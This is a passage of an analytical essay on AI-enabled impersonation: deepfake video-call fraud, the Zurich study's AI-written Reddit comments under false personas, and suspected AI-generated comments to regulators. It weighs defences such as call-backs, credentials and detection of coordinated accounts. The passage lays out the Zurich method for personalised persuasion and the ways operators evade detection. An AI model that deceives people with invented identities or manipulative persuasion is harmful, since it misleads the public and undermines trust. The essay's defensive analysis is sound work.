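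Asking the officer a simple question would probably have exposed the recording. Hong Kong police advise asking callers to turn their heads, which would have worked here, but that advice is becoming less reliable because the FBI now warns that scammers generate video for real-time chats.

A bank that required the real officer's signature for transfers to new recipients, as suggested earlier, would have blocked the first of the 15 payments. Meeting software that marked which participants had joined from company accounts might have revealed an outsider. The domain in the original email might have too, if it was wrong and the employee checked it. Ordinary video calls have no provenance records. A personhood credential would have been useless because the fraudsters were real people.

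Hong Kong's police began counting deepfake frauds separately in 2023 and had recorded only three by the end of May 2024. One was the Arup case, and another closely resembled it. In that case, someone posing as a chief financial officer based in Britain held a video conference of nearly 30 minutes and obtained almost HK$4 million.

### Invented people on Reddit

Users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a mark called a delta to any comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used accounts there to post AI-written arguments. The accounts left 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder.

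*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary, describes how they produced a comment:

1. Software chose a new post and assigned it at random to one of three approaches.
2. For the personalised approach, a model inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments.
3. Language models wrote 16 possible replies.
4. Another model compared the replies in a knockout tournament.
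5. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and the account posted it after a delay of at least ten minutes.

| Approach | Comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% |
| Using only the post itself | 16.8% |
| Trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% |
| Human users | 2.7% |

Personalisation made little difference, and the gap between the top two rows could easily be chance. The gap between AI and humans is far too large for that, but some of the AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Users may have awarded those accounts deltas as much for the false identity as for the argument. The researchers also dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because they had since been deleted, and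 the people who wrote them may have been easier or harder to persuade than the rest.

The experiment is still strong evidence about sockpuppets. Users could judge each account only by its name and history, and over four months none of them raised concerns that AI had written the comments.

Of the five mechanisms, only a personhood credential would have hindered the team. It would have limited each member to a few accounts, and one account can't convincingly present its owner as a trauma counsellor in one thread and as a male rape victim with different personal details in another. But each member could still have used a valid credential to post as one invented person. A badge could verify a counsellor's profession, but people who describe being abused have good reason not to prove who they are.

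The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules against AI comments but defended the study as too important not to do. The university's ethics committee had approved it. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* objects that the approval covered arguments based on values and that the experiment then went further. Live Science reports that Reddit threatened to sue. The researchers had a methodological reason not to warn the posters, since people who know they are in an experiment may behave differently, but that does not explain why they had to invent a rape victim.

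### Comments in residents' names

In June 2025 the board that regulates air quality for 17 million people around Los Angeles voted 7 to 5 against rules favouring electric heaters over gas ones. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Most proposals attract a handful. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which reprints a Los Angeles Times investigation, traces the emails to CiviClick, a company that sells AI-powered campaign software. A public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick.

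The headline overstates the evidence. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the investigation could not establish how the campaign used AI, and that CiviClick's chief executive denies that it did. CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people from its list of advocates. About 4% of them would have had to respond to produce 20,000 genuine emails, which is not absurd for people who had supported campaigns before.

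Some of the emails were suspicious. Several came from one CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Another thanked the agency's director for opposing a rule his staff had written. Agency staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and only five replied. Two confirmed their comments and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five had been a random sample, the share of false comments could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

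Two cases from 2026 also leave AI's role unclear. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that at least 85 letters that seemed to be from residents, sent to the San Francisco Bay Area's air regulator, came from a software company that uses AI. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation that could not identify who wrote nearly 12,000 comments supporting a federal rule on retirement savings, some of them in the names of dead people.

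If the regulator had accepted only one comment per personhood credential, 20,000 comments would have required credentials from 20,000 people. Residents who knew nothing of the campaign would not have supplied theirs. The credential alone would not show that a commenter lived in the district or had given their real name. A signature tied to an official identity could show both, but it would discourage people who are afraid to put their name to an opinion. Domain checks on email can prove that a message came from CiviClick's servers, so staff would know where to start investigating, while badges and provenance records have no role in this case.

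Identity checks also can't fix a counter that accepts false numbers. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov, the US government's site for proposed rules, could declare that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the public total. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a test in which one total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on another rule that had about 164,000. A verified human could have typed the same false number. The government fixed the problem by removing the question about how many people a comment represented.

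### Which mechanisms cover each other's gaps

In the table, "yes" means the mechanism would probably have stopped the deception, and "partly" means it would have helped attentive people or limited the damage. The entries are the same counterfactual judgements as above.

| Case | Domain check | Signature | Badge | Provenance record | Personhood credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake FBI agents | Partly | Partly | Partly | Hardly | Hardly |
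| Rubio on Signal | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Arup | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Reddit personas | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Residents' comments | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |

Provenance looks weak in this table partly because of the cases chosen. Two of the five involve only text, and none depends on proving that a photograph is authentic, which is what provenance records do best.

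A domain check and a personhood credential work well together because the check verifies an account's name and the credential limits how many accounts each person can hold. If the operators of the Pravda network had to show both, they could still open a correctly named account for each of their hundreds of domains, but they would need enough people to hold them all. Domain handles and badges from trusted verifiers also complement each other, because the badge helps readers who don't know the newspaper's domain and the domain lets others check the badge.

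That second pair fails together if someone hijacks the account, as hackers did with Microsoft's on X, because the hijacker gets both.

In other combinations, the shared weakness is harder to see. A company's email, website certificate and Bluesky handle can all depend on one DNS account, so anyone who breaks into it can pass all three checks and also receive the company's password-reset emails. A document-based badge and a personhood credential may both rely on the same stolen passport. Many people also use one phone number for account recovery, bank alerts and calls from colleagues. A fraudster can compromise all three at once through a SIM swap, which involves persuading the mobile operator to move the number to another SIM card.

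Suppose, hypothetically, that an attacker can get past each of two independent checks 10% of the time, and so past both 1% of the time. If both checks can also be reset through one phone number, which the attacker can take over 5% of the time, the attacker succeeds in about 6% of attempts (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01). A third check that resets through the same number cannot bring that below 5%.

### Calling back

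When someone is misusing a genuine credential, the credential can't reveal it, and people have to use another channel. The World Economic Forum (2025) lists calls to pre-verified numbers among the best practices against deepfakes. For a payment, the procedure could be:

1. The accountant ends the call or closes the message.
2. She rings the finance director on a number that the company recorded before the request arrived.
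3. The director states the amount and the recipient without prompting.
4. A colleague who did not take the original call releases the money.

A fraudster can fake the number shown on an incoming call, but even a perfect voice clone can't divert an outgoing call to them. The call-back therefore survives cheap AI impersonation, unless the accountant takes the number from the suspicious message or a SIM swap has redirected the real one. The Arup employee called back a week late, after making all 15 transfers.

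Calling back also helps against thieves who want the account itself. The FBI received over 5,100 reports of account takeovers in 2025 by late November, with losses above $262 million, or about $51,000 per report, according to The Star's *FBI warns of rapidly growing scam targeting everyday accounts* (2025). The thieves often pretend to be bank staff, and a customer who gets such a call can hang up and ring the number on their card. Many thieves also use copies of bank websites, where a passkey would not work.

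The FBI (2025) recommends that families agree on a secret word. Recordings used to clone a person's voice don't reveal the word unless the person says it in one of them. The person receiving the call should ask for the word and never offer it first, because a scammer who hears it once can use it to deceive the rest of the family.

None of this works well on strangers or crowds. Nobody has a trusted number for an invented Reddit user. Someone who has rented out a credential can answer the phone and confirm that everything is fine. The Los Angeles regulator tried the equivalent of a callback when it contacted 172 people, but 167 never answered. Asking every commenter to click a confirmation link when they submit their comment would get more replies, but a campaign that supplies the email addresses could also click the links.

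### Limits on new accounts

A platform can restrict what a new account may do, for example by blocking links in messages to strangers or leaving its votes out of public totals for a month. The Rubio account was less than three weeks old when the State Department sent its warning on 3 July. A notice on each message showing the account's age would have been a useful clue, since a foreign minister might doubt that the secretary of state had joined Signal so recently.

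Account-age limits are more useful against impersonators in a hurry than against patient operations, because sockpuppet operators can wait while AI keeps their accounts plausible. Attackers can also buy old accounts. The Zurich accounts collected over 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, through the comments they were created to post.

The equivalent for hijacked accounts is a limit on unusual actions. A bank can hold the first payment to a new recipient for a day, and a platform can delay a post about cryptocurrency from an account that has never mentioned it. These limits occasionally annoy the real owner, but they don't depend on recognising a fake voice.

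### Detecting coordinated behaviour

Platforms can also look for accounts that act together. AI can easily vary what the accounts write, but shared internet connections, payments and targets are harder to disguise because varying them costs money. In the Los Angeles case, the repeated sender address was better evidence than the wording.

Yang and Menczer, who documented the network of 1,140 AI-run accounts on X mentioned earlier, found that its pattern of coordination exposed it, while software for recognising AI-written text could not tell its accounts from people's. But the operators had been careless. Some accounts had posted a chatbot's refusals, including the statement that it was an AI language model, and a competent operation would filter those out.

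More recent evidence is mixed. Platforms removed half of the fake accounts in the Riga test within five weeks, but those accounts were used to sell engagement in bulk, and Reddit's users never raised suspicions about the Zurich accounts. Platforms' own reports don't show how well detection works, because they cover only the accounts removed and not the ones missed. To measure that, outsiders would have to plant their own AI-run accounts and see how long they lasted, preferably without deceiving real users as the Zurich team did.

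False positives limit how strict a detector can be. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, 10,000 of them fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 1% of the genuine accounts. It would flag 9,000 fake accounts and 9,900 genuine ones. Genuine activists also share wording and post at the same times, and form letters to a regulator are legitimate if the people named on them agreed to send them. It is therefore better to require further proof from a flagged account than to delete it.

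Detection also becomes more valuable when accounts are expensive to replace. If an account lasts five weeks before the platform removes it, a ten-cent phone verification costs its operator two cents a week, or $200 a week for 10,000 accounts. Sellers reportedly asked $30 for a World ID in 2023. At that price, the same 10,000 accounts would cost $60,000 a week if the site permanently banned each credential it caught.
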